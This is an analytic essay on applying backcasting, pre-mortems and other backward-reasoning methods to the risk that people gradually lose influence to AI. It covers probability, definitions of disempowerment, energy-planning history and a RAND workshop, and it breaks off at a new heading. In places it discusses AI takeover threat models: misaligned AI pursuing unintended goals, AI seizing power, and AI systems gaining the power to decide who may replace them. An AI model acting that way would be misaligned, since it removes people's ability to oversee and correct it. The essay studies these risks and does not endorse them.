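# Reasoning Backward from Human Disempowerment: Backcasting and the Pre-mortem

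## Reasoning forward and reasoning backward about the future

In backward reasoning about the future, an analyst assumes a future condition and then works out how the world could have reached it. Forecasting, the more familiar approach, starts from what people know about the present and works toward what they expect. Planners, engineers, intelligence analysts and project managers have each developed backward methods for their own purposes. Some analysts now apply the same kind of reasoning to the risk that people gradually lose influence over the societies they live in.

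A forecaster might notice that companies leave more of their hiring decisions to software each year, extend the trend, and estimate what share of those decisions software will make in 2035. An analyst reasoning backward could start by imagining a country in 2060 where people still vote, sit on boards and sign documents but no longer control the institutions they nominally run. The analyst takes that outcome as given and asks how it came about, including who handed over which decisions and when someone could have refused.

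Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021), in *Looking backward to the future*, illustrate the two directions with electric vehicles. A forecaster starts from the present and explores the many futures that could follow if electric vehicles became more abundant, looking for consequences such as effects on infrastructure, manufacturing costs and the way people drive. A planner working backward starts from a future people want, in which electric vehicles are the dominant mode of transport, and looks for the barriers and levers on the different routes to it.

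Planners developed the backward method for futures they wanted to reach. An analyst of human disempowerment starts from a feared future and works back in much the same way, but looks for steps to avoid.

Engineers have long reasoned both forward and backward about the same machine. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) contrast "forward-stepping" methods, which begin with a basic cause and trace its effects, with a "backward-stepping" process, which begins with a failure, such as that of a main engine, and deduces what could have caused it. Engineers working backward after an accident can check each suspected cause against the wreckage, and those working backward before one at least have failure data for many of the parts. An analyst writing about 2060 has no wreckage and very little comparable data, which is a large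 part of why backward reasoning is harder to trust in that case.

The imagined country of 2060 illustrates what researchers call the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the claim that as advanced AI spreads, people will have incentives to hand it more and more control over the economy, politics and culture, until human interests no longer count for much. This could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power for themselves, and without a sudden leap in what the systems can do. CBS News covered the idea in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called the prospect "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is, and that it is uncertain what anyone could do if the risk is real.

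Gradual disempowerment is hard to forecast. An election forecaster has a date, a rule for deciding who won, and a record of earlier elections, and an insurer can count past fires. Gradual disempowerment has no single event to put a date on, because it would consist of a great many handovers, most of which might look sensible when people made them. It also has no past case to count. Groups of people have lost influence over their governments many times, but they lost it to other people. A forecaster can still extrapolate parts of the process, such as the share of hiring decisions that software makes, but choosing which parts to track requires some picture of where they might end up, so analysts start with that picture.

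That is a reason of convenience. A future is no more likely because it is hard to forecast, and the lack of a better method is weak evidence that the remaining one is good.

### Four backward methods

**Backcasting** means choosing a future condition, then working back to the present to find the steps that lead to it. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for environment and development problems, over periods of 20 to 100 years. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends it to officials who do not know how to achieve the future they want, or whether they can.

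**The pre-mortem** is an exercise for a group that already has a plan. In the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout taken from a 2003 book by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has ended in a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball does not show why the plan failed, so each member writes down possible reasons. Klein devised the exercise more than 30 years ago, and McDermott (2023), of the US research organisation MITRE, reports that a group can finish it in under half an hour.

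**What-if analysis** comes from intelligence work. The analyst assumes that an event has occurred and explains how it could have happened. Huber (2025), a former FBI intelligence supervisor, considers it particularly useful for unlikely events that would have a high impact.

**A fault tree** is a diagram that breaks one failure, which engineers call the top event, into the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it.

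| Method | What the analyst fixes in advance | Question to answer | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, for comparison | Present conditions and trends | Where do these lead? | A range of possible futures, sometimes with probabilities |
| Backcasting | A future condition, traditionally a desired one | What has to happen between now and then? | One or more pathways, and a shared view of the actions required |
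| Pre-mortem | The failure of one particular plan | Why did it fail? | A list of reasons, which the group can use to repair the plan |
| What-if analysis | An event, treated as having occurred | What course of events led up to it? | Scenarios, with indicators to watch for |
| Fault tree | One undesired top event | Which combinations of smaller failures would produce it? | A diagram, the smallest sufficient combinations and, where data exist, a probability |

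Among the four backward methods, only the fault tree comes with a standard way to calculate how likely the end state is, and it works only when engineers can estimate the probabilities of the smaller failures. With the other three, the analyst assumes the end state at the outset, which gives no information about its likelihood. This is not a serious flaw in the settings where these methods are normally used. A transport planner wants to know whether a desired future can be reached, and a project leader wants a list of weak points and does not much care whether the imagined failure was an accurate prediction.

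Human disempowerment is different because readers of a backward account of it usually also want to know how likely it is and which steps would actually cause it. Answering these questions takes a little probability theory.

### Conditional probability and the prior

A commuter aims for the same train on 200 mornings a year and misses it on 10 of them. A friend who knows nothing else about a given morning should put the chance of a missed train at 10 in 200, or 5%. This is the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before considering new evidence. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, such as the chance of a missed train on a morning with coffee, written P(miss | coffee).

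Suppose the commuter now reasons backward from the 10 missed trains and finds that 9 of them came after coffee at home. That is 90% of the misses, but the commuter makes coffee on 180 of the 200 mornings, which is also 90%. The chance of a miss given coffee is 9 in 180, or 5%. This equals the prior, so knowing about the coffee doesn't change the estimate.

The commuter left the house after 7:50 on 8 of the 10 mornings with a missed train, slightly fewer than the number with coffee. But the commuter left that late on only 30 mornings all year, so the chance of a miss given a late start is 8 in 30, or about 27%. Although coffee came before more of the misses, a miss was more likely after a late start than after coffee. By that measure, coffee is harmless and the late start is worth worrying about.

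Bayes' theorem connects the two kinds of figure. For any sign A and outcome B:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

For the late start this gives 0.80 × 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.27 again. By looking back from the missed trains, the commuter can learn only the first of these numbers, P(A | B), which is how often the sign came before the outcome. To get the prior, P(B), and the overall frequency of the sign, P(A), the commuter has to look at all the mornings, including the uneventful ones.

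Even the right conditional probability does not establish a cause. Say the commuter left the bed unmade on 20 mornings and missed the train on 6 of them, a rate of 30%, higher than for the late start. Making the bed would not help, because oversleeping causes both the unmade bed and the missed train. There are three separate questions: how often A precedes B, how often B follows A, and whether A leads to B, in the sense that preventing A would make B rarer.

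The same problem arises with the imagined country of 2060. Almost any account of how it arose will include a period in which governments came to rely on AI for advice. This step seems important because it appears in every version of the story, but it may also appear in nearly every future in which people keep their influence. If so, it is like the commuter's coffee and does little to distinguish the two outcomes. To tell whether it is more like the late start, the analyst needs to know how common the step is across all possible futures and how likely disempowerment was to begin with. The commuter can estimate such figures from 200 mornings, but the analyst has only one history, which is still going on, so both figures have to come from judgment.

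The estimate that results from reasoning backward depends mostly on the analyst's prior probability of disempowerment. Two analysts might agree that some step would occur in 90% of the futures that end in disempowerment and in 60% of all futures. Seeing the step happen should multiply each analyst's probability of disempowerment by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. An analyst who began at 1% would move to 1.5%, and one who began at 20% would move to 30%. Although they agree on everything the backward exercise could tell them, the second analyst's estimate is still 20 times the first's.

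Conditional probability also matters along a pathway. In the accident sequences that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe, the probability of each event is conditional on the events before it, so the chance that a second system holds is estimated given the initial fault and the first system's failure. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence once the initial fault has occurred. If an analyst tells a story of disempowerment in five steps and judges each one 80% likely given everything before it, the full story has a probability of about 33%. The story is more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step is likely. The end state could be more probable, since other stories may lead to it, but the analyst would have to think of those stories to include them in the estimate.

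Reasoning backward is limited by what the analyst can think of. Huber says what-if analysis reduces cognitive bias because it shifts attention from an event's consequences to the signs that would come before it. Stamatelatos and colleagues say fault trees and related techniques have repeatedly uncovered weaknesses that some of the best engineering experts missed, but they caution that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic. DPMC has a similar worry about backcasting, and tells officials to explore the range of possible futures in a separate exercise first, so that they don't pick a future that simply projects the present forward. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the academic literature on the pre-mortem as thin.

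An analyst who believes that dependence on AI advisers is the dangerous step will tend to write an imagined history of 2060 in which that dependence causes human disempowerment, and the belief will then look like a finding. It is therefore unclear whether people who reason backward from disempowerment discover its causes or repeat what they already believed.

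## What counts as a state of human disempowerment

An analyst who reasons backward has to specify exactly which outcome the reasoning starts from. Engineers often find this easy, because they can check whether a rocket engine shut down on command or kept burning. The imagined country of 2060, with its powerless voters, is much less definite. Two analysts could accept that description while one pictures a few thousand families who own the machines and give them orders, and the other pictures a country where nobody gives orders that matter. Their histories of how the country got there would differ from the first step back, and they could easily mistake this for a disagreement about causes.

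Human disempowerment is, roughly, a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over their economy, government and culture. To reason backward from it, the analyst has to specify who has lost influence, over what, to what degree, by what date, and whether they could get it back.

### Existing definitions

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026), *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) covers loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state, and describes people who become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The loss can be relative, where people hold a smaller share of all influence but may be able to do more than before, or absolute, where they can do less. The description is clearer about what people lose influence over than about how much they must lose, because "meaningfully" sets no threshold. *AI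 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define gradual disempowerment clearly, even within the narrower field of military AI.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a different process, in which AI systems actively seize power, and asks what people would lose. Bales separates three losses:

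- Domination is illegitimate power over people, meaning an ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players without dominating them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a good life, including food, shelter and friendships.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

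People could eat well and raise happy children while having no say in the direction of their civilisation. They would then be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Of the three, disenfranchisement comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is harder to reach than it sounds because the whole species would have to lose its influence, and Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence.

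Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade events in a neighbouring problem, loss of control over AI systems, by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. In their scheme, a deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

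Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method, and the method would indeed suit it poorly. They use economic cost as a proxy for severity, on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for a cost of $1 to 100 for a cost of $550 trillion. The threshold between their categories of deviation and bounded loss, about $1.4 billion, falls at 62. A country whose economy booms while its citizens lose all say over it might score close to 0. They also use the same dollar figure for persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both axes. Someone studying disempowerment needs to distinguish a severe but reversible loss from a milder, irreversible one. The two axes are useful for that, but they need measures other than economic cost.

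### A definition in five parts

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to count loss of control by every human being, most people in a country, or some smaller group. Disempowerment of individuals is a separate matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines it in people's use of language models, and describes the kind studied by Kulveit's group as more permanent, structural and pervasive. A country could have many citizens who rely too heavily on chatbots and still have working elections.

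To judge whether humans have lost control of the economy, government and culture, an analyst can pick decisions that stand for these broad areas, such as tax rates, who gets jobs and credit, and what schools teach. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. People who get their way on these decisions therefore don't necessarily control them, just as someone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want every morning without controlling the sun.

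Disempowerment is a matter of degree, and researchers could measure it by comparing how often popular and unpopular changes happen. They could list 100 changes that a clear majority of adults wants and 100 that a clear majority opposes, then count how many of each happen within ten years. If 45 of the popular changes and 15 of the unpopular ones happen, the 30-point gap suggests that public opinion has some influence. If the figures for 2060 are 62 and 61, people are getting more of the changes they want than before but have almost no influence over which changes happen.

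The measure fails if machines shape what people want as well as what governments do. Opinion and policy would then match, and the gap would look healthy, for the same reason that an unmade bed goes with a missed train: one cause produces both. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system, deals with this by holding the person's original goals fixed. In simplified form, the index is:

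disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − expected V(t)

Here V(alone) is the value the person could have attained without the adviser, and V(t) is the value they can expect on their current course, both judged by the goals they had at the start. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can expect 7 after a year of advice, the index is 3, even if the adviser has persuaded them to be happy with 7. If the advice takes them to 12, the index is −2, which means they have gained. The index is only as accurate as its estimate of what would have happened without the adviser, which is hard to make for one person and much harder for a country.

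The date chosen for the end state affects what kind of country the analyst will imagine. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people might live in comfort for a long time after losing much of their power, and that the frightening phase would come later, when land or energy became scarce again. An analyst who sets the end state in the comfortable period doesn't need to account for scarcity, but would probably need to if it were set fifty years later.

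*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. Neither dependence on machines alone nor a temporary handover meets this standard. In this account, people keep meaningful influence as long as they have a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, even if they don't supervise every action.

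### Hard cases

Suppose a state still holds elections, but its officials approve machine recommendations without reading them. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice, and thinks voters may feel better represented as a result, at least in the short run. Unread approvals alone don't show disempowerment, since ministers have always signed papers they hadn't read. Voters still have influence if a new government can give the machines new goals and the recommendations change accordingly. But if every new government receives the same recommendations, and nobody in government can judge or replace the system, the country is disempowered despite its elections.

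Citizens who are rich but have no say are disempowered too. Duvenaud compares them with monarchs, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the Kulveit paper, points out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally don't think of that as a bad thing. This is a fair objection to calling the end state a catastrophe, but the aristocrats still lost their influence. It is better not to define disempowerment as bad, because an analyst who does will discard the comfortable futures at the outset and consider only histories that contain a calamity.

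Bales describes a stranger version of the case, in which humanity runs a flourishing Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Bales classes this as disenfranchisement, because people would have no say in civilisation at the largest scale, but admits some would deny it is disempowerment. It isn't disempowerment by the rough definition above, because these people still influence their own economy, government and culture.

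People who delegate willingly and could take power back are not disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues that, for individuals, deferring to an AI system is neither a problem in itself nor a sign of disempowerment. But it is hard to tell from outside whether people could still take back a power they haven't used for decades. A city that has let machines run its water supply for thirty years may have a legal right to take over again but no engineer who knows how. Regular drills would help test this. If the city can run its own water supply for a week each year, its delegation is probably still voluntary.

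Definitions disagree most about the case in which a few owners rule through machines and everyone else loses influence. It isn't disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, because some humans still shape civilisation, though Bales accepts that a group using AI to seize power would disempower everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials once states no longer need their citizens' labour. But it finds little argument in Kulveit and colleagues' paper that this small group would lose power too, unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers didn't intend. Whether the group keeps power might not matter much to most citizens, who have no influence either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone looking for causes.

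The last case is a population that never had much influence. Chin and colleagues cite the objection that humanity never had control to lose. Duvenaud's history gives this some support, since he says ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. Whether the subjects of a present-day dictatorship could become disempowered depends on the baseline. Compared with their own past, they have little influence to lose. But they might have gained influence in a future without AI, as many populations did over the last two centuries, and compared with that future they could lose a lot. The second comparison seems closer to what people worry about, but it requires the analyst to imagine two futures, one with the loss and one without it, before reasoning backward.

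### The vagueness problem

Suppose a government makes a thousand kinds of decision and hands one kind over to machines every twelve days, from January 2027 until the last in November 2059. At the start people plainly have influence, and at the end, if they can't take any of the decisions back, they don't. Yet no single handover seems to make the difference. If people who make 614 kinds of decision have influence, surely people who make 613 do too. Repeating that step leads eventually to the absurd conclusion that people who decide nothing still have influence. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else.

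An analyst who works backward from 2060 won't find a single day on which people lost their influence. Stix and colleagues say loss of control could be a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

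One answer is to use a graded scale instead of looking for a date. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a number between 0, for none, and 1, for strong influence. An analyst can then say that influence fell from 0.6 to 0.1 without naming a moment when it disappeared. But they say that their interval is not a calibrated scale and that it leaves open how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has half the influence they might have, or one where half the people have full influence and the rest have none. The analyst would also have to decide how to weigh a loss of influence over culture against one over taxation, and the score could depend heavily on that choice.

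A stipulated cut-off is simpler. The analyst might declare people disempowered when the gap between popular and unpopular changes drops below 5 points. This gives the end state a date and lets two analysts check that they mean the same thing. But nothing special happens at 5. A country at 6 points is in practically the same condition as one at 4, and an analyst working backward may give too much weight to whatever minor event moved the figure from 6 to 4.

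A reversibility test draws the line where people could no longer regain their influence if they tried. This makes some sense because a loss people can undo is less serious than one they can't. The test also weakens the paradox, because handovers differ in importance. Giving machines the power to decide who may replace them would matter more than a hundred handovers of tasks like issuing parking permits. But reversibility also comes in degrees. Almost any loss can be reversed with enough effort and sacrifice, and analysts would have to guess beforehand how much it would take. Waiting wouldn't settle the question either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out, about the collapse of civilisations, that a failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. And if only permanent losses count, sixty years without influence followed by a successful revolt would not be disempowerment,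 which seems wrong.

For backward reasoning, a cut-off joined to a time-limited test of reversibility is probably the most workable compromise:

> In 2060, in a country that held competitive elections in 2026, the gap between popular and unpopular changes across government, the economy and culture is below 5 points. A determined majority of adults could not bring it back above 5 points within 20 years.

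The 5 points and the 20 years are arbitrary, and an analyst should try other values to see whether the resulting history changes much. The specification also does not cover the owners.

### Two end states and the causes they allow

If a description of human disempowerment doesn't say who directs the machines, one analyst may assume that a few thousand owners and officials still do, while another may assume that nobody does, not even the wealthy or people in office.

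| End state in 2060 | What the analyst has to explain | Causes the exercise can find | Causes it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few owners and officials rule | Why they could ignore everyone else | Concentrated ownership, less need for workers and soldiers, a deliberate seizure of power | The owners' own loss of control, since they still have it |
| Nobody has influence | Why even the most powerful people lost theirs | Competition that leaves owners no real choice, systems too complex to direct, misaligned AI | A lasting human takeover, since its leaders would still be in charge |

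The two analysts might agree on everything that happens until 2045 and still give different advice. The first would probably recommend spreading ownership and protecting elections. The second might think spreading ownership does little good, because a million owners under competitive pressure could lose control as surely as a thousand. That analyst would look for ways to limit the competition instead.

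Two analysts who work backward from different end states can write different histories without either showing that the other is wrong. An analyst who starts from a world where nobody has influence must include a step at which the owners lose control, because the end state requires one, and a competent writer will find something plausible to put there. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions that step. The analyst has therefore assumed the answer to the most disputed part of the argument, and working backward, however carefully, will not test it.

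## Backcasting, from energy planning to feared futures

Backcasting began among energy planners, who wanted the futures they reasoned from and meant to bring them about.

### Two energy paths

The method goes back to a *Foreign Affairs* article by a physicist who then represented Friends of the Earth in Britain. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two paths that the United States might follow over the next 50 years. The "hard path" extended recent policy, with the country using more and more energy, much of it electricity from large coal and nuclear plants. The "soft path" combined more efficient energy use with renewable sources matched to each task in scale and quality, plus some fossil-fuel technologies for the transition.

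Lovins arrived at the hard path by extending official projections, which implied 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 1,000 to 1,600 new coal mines by 2000. Construction from 1976 to 1985 alone would cost more than $1 trillion and take up about three-quarters of the country's net private investment, compared with a quarter in recent years. New coal-fired power stations cost roughly $150,000 for each extra barrel of oil equivalent they delivered per day. Saving a barrel a day through insulation, better engines and similar measures generally cost less than $8,000.

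Forecasters had treated energy demand as a given. According to Lovins, official forecasts as late as 1972 ignored both conservation and the effect of prices on energy use. Lovins later said in Trellis, a sustainability news site, that "policy imagination was stuck" before the article. Lovins started from what people want energy for, such as warm rooms and transport, and asked how little energy could provide it.

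Critics soon published ten essays against the article in a book, *Soft vs hard energy paths*. But Lovins's scenario came much closer to actual total demand than the forecasts did. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared 1970s projections of US energy use in 2000 with actual use. The country used 105 exajoules, less than almost every forecaster except Lovins had thought plausible. According to RMI, the energy institute that Lovins co-founded, the US in 2012 used half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of productivity, close to the soft-path graph.

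This is weaker evidence for backcasting than it looks. As RMI acknowledges, the country still relied heavily on fossil fuels in 2012, so only the demand half of the vision had come true. Craig and colleagues say forecasters did not foresee that the economy would become more efficient in response to the oil shocks of the 1970s, which suggests that high oil prices caused at least some of the efficiency gains Lovins wanted policy to bring about. It is also a single case, which people remember partly because it turned out well.

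### Robinson's recipe

John Robinson, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, credited Lovins with the backward style of analysis and named it backcasting. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), he proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how the country could meet them. In 1988 he argued that people also have to unlearn the dominant views about the future, because those views limit which questions they ask. He also argued that a wider group than the usual experts should take part. His 1990 paper laid out a sequence of steps and extended the method beyond energy. In it he also mentioned that people could backcast from undesirable futures to find out how to avoid them.

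The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg defended the approach in a 1996 article, *Essence of Backcasting*. Forecasts are based on dominant trends, so they are unlikely to identify solutions that break with those trends. Dreborg thought backcasting particularly useful for complex, persistent problems that need major change over a long period, especially when the trends are part of the problem and when people's choices harm others.

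Human disempowerment fits this description well. If institutions keep handing decisions to machines, extending the trend leads to the problem and doesn't show how to avoid it. One firm's choice to automate can also reduce the influence of people outside the firm. But Dreborg was writing about the search for solutions, so his argument gives good reason to backcast from a future in which people have kept their influence, and less reason to start from one in which they have lost it.

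Robinson's 1990 recipe has six steps. Suppose a country of 10 million people uses 1,000 petajoules of energy a year, 800 from fossil fuels and 200 from renewable sources. (A petajoule is roughly the energy in 160,000 barrels of oil.)

1. Determine the objectives. The government wants the country to stop burning fossil fuels within 30 years, by 2056, while people stay as warm and mobile as they are now.
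2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. Fossil-fuel use must be zero in 2056. Land is scarce, so renewable sources can supply at most 700 petajoules a year.
3. Describe the present system. Buildings use 400 petajoules, transport 300 and industry 300. Many homes have gas boilers, which last 20 years.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning the ones that planners don't control. The planners assume that a larger, richer population will want 60% more heating, transport and goods by 2056. At today's efficiency that would take 1,600 petajoules.
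5. Construct the scenario. If the country doubles its energy efficiency, it will need 800 petajoules, which is 100 too many. The planners therefore raise the efficiency gain to 1,600 / 700, or about 2.3 times, which requires an improvement of 2.8% a year for 30 years. Renewable supply has to grow by 500 petajoules, or about 17 a year. The last gas boiler has to go by 2056, so shops must stop selling them by 2036.
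6. Analyse the impacts. If the programme costs $250 billion, the country will spend a little over $8 billion a year on it. Gas workers will lose their jobs, and wind and solar farms will cover all the land available for them.

If voters wouldn't accept these impacts, the planners revise the scenario. They could import 100 petajoules of renewable power a year. Doubling efficiency would then be enough, but the country would depend on a neighbour. Robinson wanted backcasting to bring out such trade-offs and compare the feasibility and the social, environmental and political implications of different futures, not to produce a blueprint.

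### Feasible and likely

Backcasting is good at producing results like the 2036 date for gas boilers. The date follows from the target and the life of a boiler, and a forecaster extrapolating from boiler sales would have no reason to arrive at it. The effect of delay is also easy to calculate. If the country puts off building renewable supply until 2036, it will have to add 25 petajoules a year instead of 17.

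The planners can also check whether the efficiency target is within reach. RMI cites the American record, in which efficiency doubled between 1975 and 2012, an improvement of about 1.9% a year. The imagined country needs 2.8% a year for three decades, about one and a half times that rate, which is demanding but not absurd.

None of this gives the probability that the country will stop burning fossil fuels by 2056. Robinson defines backcasting as concerned with "how desirable futures can be obtained" and not with which futures are likely, in a passage that The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) reproduces from Dreborg. A plan can be feasible and affordable but very unlikely to happen, for instance because no government lasts long enough to carry it out.

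Backcasting still involves prediction, even though it leaves out likelihood. The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, points out that backcasting assumes causality just as forecasting does. For example, the claim that gas boilers will be gone 20 years after the last sale is a small forecast, and it would be wrong if owners learned to keep old boilers running. A backcast is only as sound as the forecasts that link its steps, so analysts sometimes run the pathway forward to check whether it still leads to the chosen future.

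A target is of little use without a pathway for reaching it. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to cut American oil imports to zero by 1980. According to Craig and colleagues, the plan's graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. Working back from 1980 would probably have shown that seven years was too short to end imports.

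### When the future is feared

Robinson's suggestion that people could backcast from undesirable futures is a bigger change than it sounds. Lovins also had a feared future, the hard path, but he reached it by extending projections forward. Working back from a feared future differs from this in several ways.

A desired end state gives the planner a goal. In the 1990s, a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology had a target called "factor 20". It assumed that by the middle of the 21st century there would be twice as many people, each five times as rich, and it aimed to halve the total burden on the environment. The burden per unit of wealth therefore had to fall by a factor of 2 × 5 × 2, or 20, and engineers could check whether a new food or washing process met that standard. A feared end state identifies only what to avoid. "Not disempowered in 2060" covers an enormous number of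 futures, some of them terrible for other reasons.

The Natural Step, a nonprofit founded in Sweden that has worked with companies such as Ikea, partly avoids this problem by backcasting from principles instead of a detailed picture. Any future counts as a success if it respects the principles, for example by using fewer resources and protecting ecosystems. Someone worried about human disempowerment could do the same with a principle such as "a majority of adults can reverse any handover of power to machines within 20 years". This would be a useful design exercise, but it starts from a future in which things went well, so it wouldn't show how people are most likely to lose their influence.

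Someone is usually also trying to reach a desired end state. Wilson et al. (2006) describe backcasting as a frame in which people resolve current problems "through choice". In the energy example, a ministry bans gas boilers in 2036 because it wants the world of 2056. The Dutch programme went further and ended with companies and researchers agreeing to carry out a research agenda together. People who hand over hiring decisions to software will do it to save money or keep up with a rival, and hardly ever to bring about human disempowerment, so an analyst has to explain each step by motives that people would have at the time.

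Likelihood matters much more when nobody is trying to reach the end state. A planner who wants a future can make an unlikely pathway more likely by choosing to follow it, so knowing that the pathway is feasible is often enough. Without such a planner, a feasible pathway may be one that the world would never take. A deliberate seizure of power by a few owners or officials is an exception, because they would have a plan that an analyst could try to reconstruct. But that accounts only for an end state in which a small group still rules.

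Success is also harder to recognise when the future is feared. The energy planners can check in 2036 whether renewable sources supply about 367 petajoules, as steady growth would require, and speed up if they don't. If people still run their own institutions in 2060, nobody will know for certain whether the warnings helped or the danger was never serious. Craig and colleagues rightly note that a forecast can fail because people acted on it, which makes the failure a success, but someone whose warning was simply wrong can claim the same.

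Desired and feared futures also differ in how many pathways a planner has to consider. DPMC's guidance for New Zealand officials ends with participants choosing a pathway and writing an action plan. A planner who has found one good route to a desired future can ignore the rest, but someone trying to prevent a future has to consider every route to it, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose there are five independent routes to human disempowerment, and each has a 10% chance of happening by 2060. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Closing one route completely lowers this only to 34%. If three of the routes depend on the same step, such as letting AI systems decide who may replace them, preventing that step lowers it to 19%. So backward reasoning about a feared future is most useful when it finds steps that many routes share, and a single story, however plausible,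 can't show which steps those are. The actual reductions may be smaller, because people who find one route closed may take another.

The last difference is how well anyone can check the steps. The Cynefin Co observes that backcasting studies often deal with questions where scientists and engineers can determine feasibility objectively, even if the politics is uncertain. Engineers know how long a boiler lasts, but nobody knows with similar confidence how long a ministry could rely on AI advice before its officials lost the ability to judge it. Analysts will tend to fill that gap with their own expectations.

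### The RAND workshop

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute tried backcasting on AI in a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that AI could "disempower many humans", but they left doomsday scenarios out of the exercise and asked how powerful, widespread AI might lead to a future people would want. They reason that people can become passive when asked what is most likely to happen, and that asking what they would like to happen draws their attention to what they could do.

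The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff, and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute. They split into two groups, and each group received a hopeful scenario set in 2045:

- In *Rising Choir*, humanoid robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly.
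- In *The Singularis*, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them, AI systems allocate resources, and everyone works about ten hours a week.

Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had surprised everyone by making the world flourish. A journalist then interviewed the groups about their books.

The participants had not chosen these futures, and they spent much of the morning disputing them. The *Rising Choir* group doubted the twentyfold growth, since new technology has not always raised productivity. Growing that much between 2025 and 2045 would take about 16% a year, several times the world economy's normal rate. Lempert and colleagues contrast the workshop with an earlier RAND study, Road to Zero, whose participants were already committed to ending traffic deaths in the United States. That study also started from something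 people fear, but traffic deaths can be counted, and the participants agreed that the number should be zero.

The *Singularis* group did produce a pathway. Patients with chronic illnesses ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually expand from curing illness to giving people new abilities. The group then wondered who would decide which people got these abilities. The pathway is meant to explain a happy future, but almost every step in it could also come before a bad one, in which a minority gains abilities that leave everyone else with little say. The *Rising Choir* group also saw that the changes it was discussing could end badly.

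Over lunch the organisers presented three historical cases: technologies that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied inventions such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When the groups returned to their pathways, their discussions broadened to include rebuilding institutions from the last century and how government could keep up with the technology. In the closing session, many participants expected economic power to become more concentrated, and part of the discussion was about dependence on a few cloud computing providers.

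Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, and they may be right, but the workshop can't show it. Both groups heard the historical cases after a morning of practice, so their thinking might have broadened even without them. Nor did anyone record what participants believed beforehand. The business leaders and former legislators may well have already been worried about monopolies and voiced that worry during the exercise.

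The organisers suggest changes for future workshops that would address some of this. They recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, which would probably take a second day, and giving the scenarios more detail and data. They also want a wider range of participants, including members of marginalised communities. They suggest a formal evaluation, with surveys before and after and a comparison between workshops with and without historical cases. The surveys would help show whether backward reasoning finds anything new, because they would separate what participants concluded from what they already thought.

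### Starting from a loss

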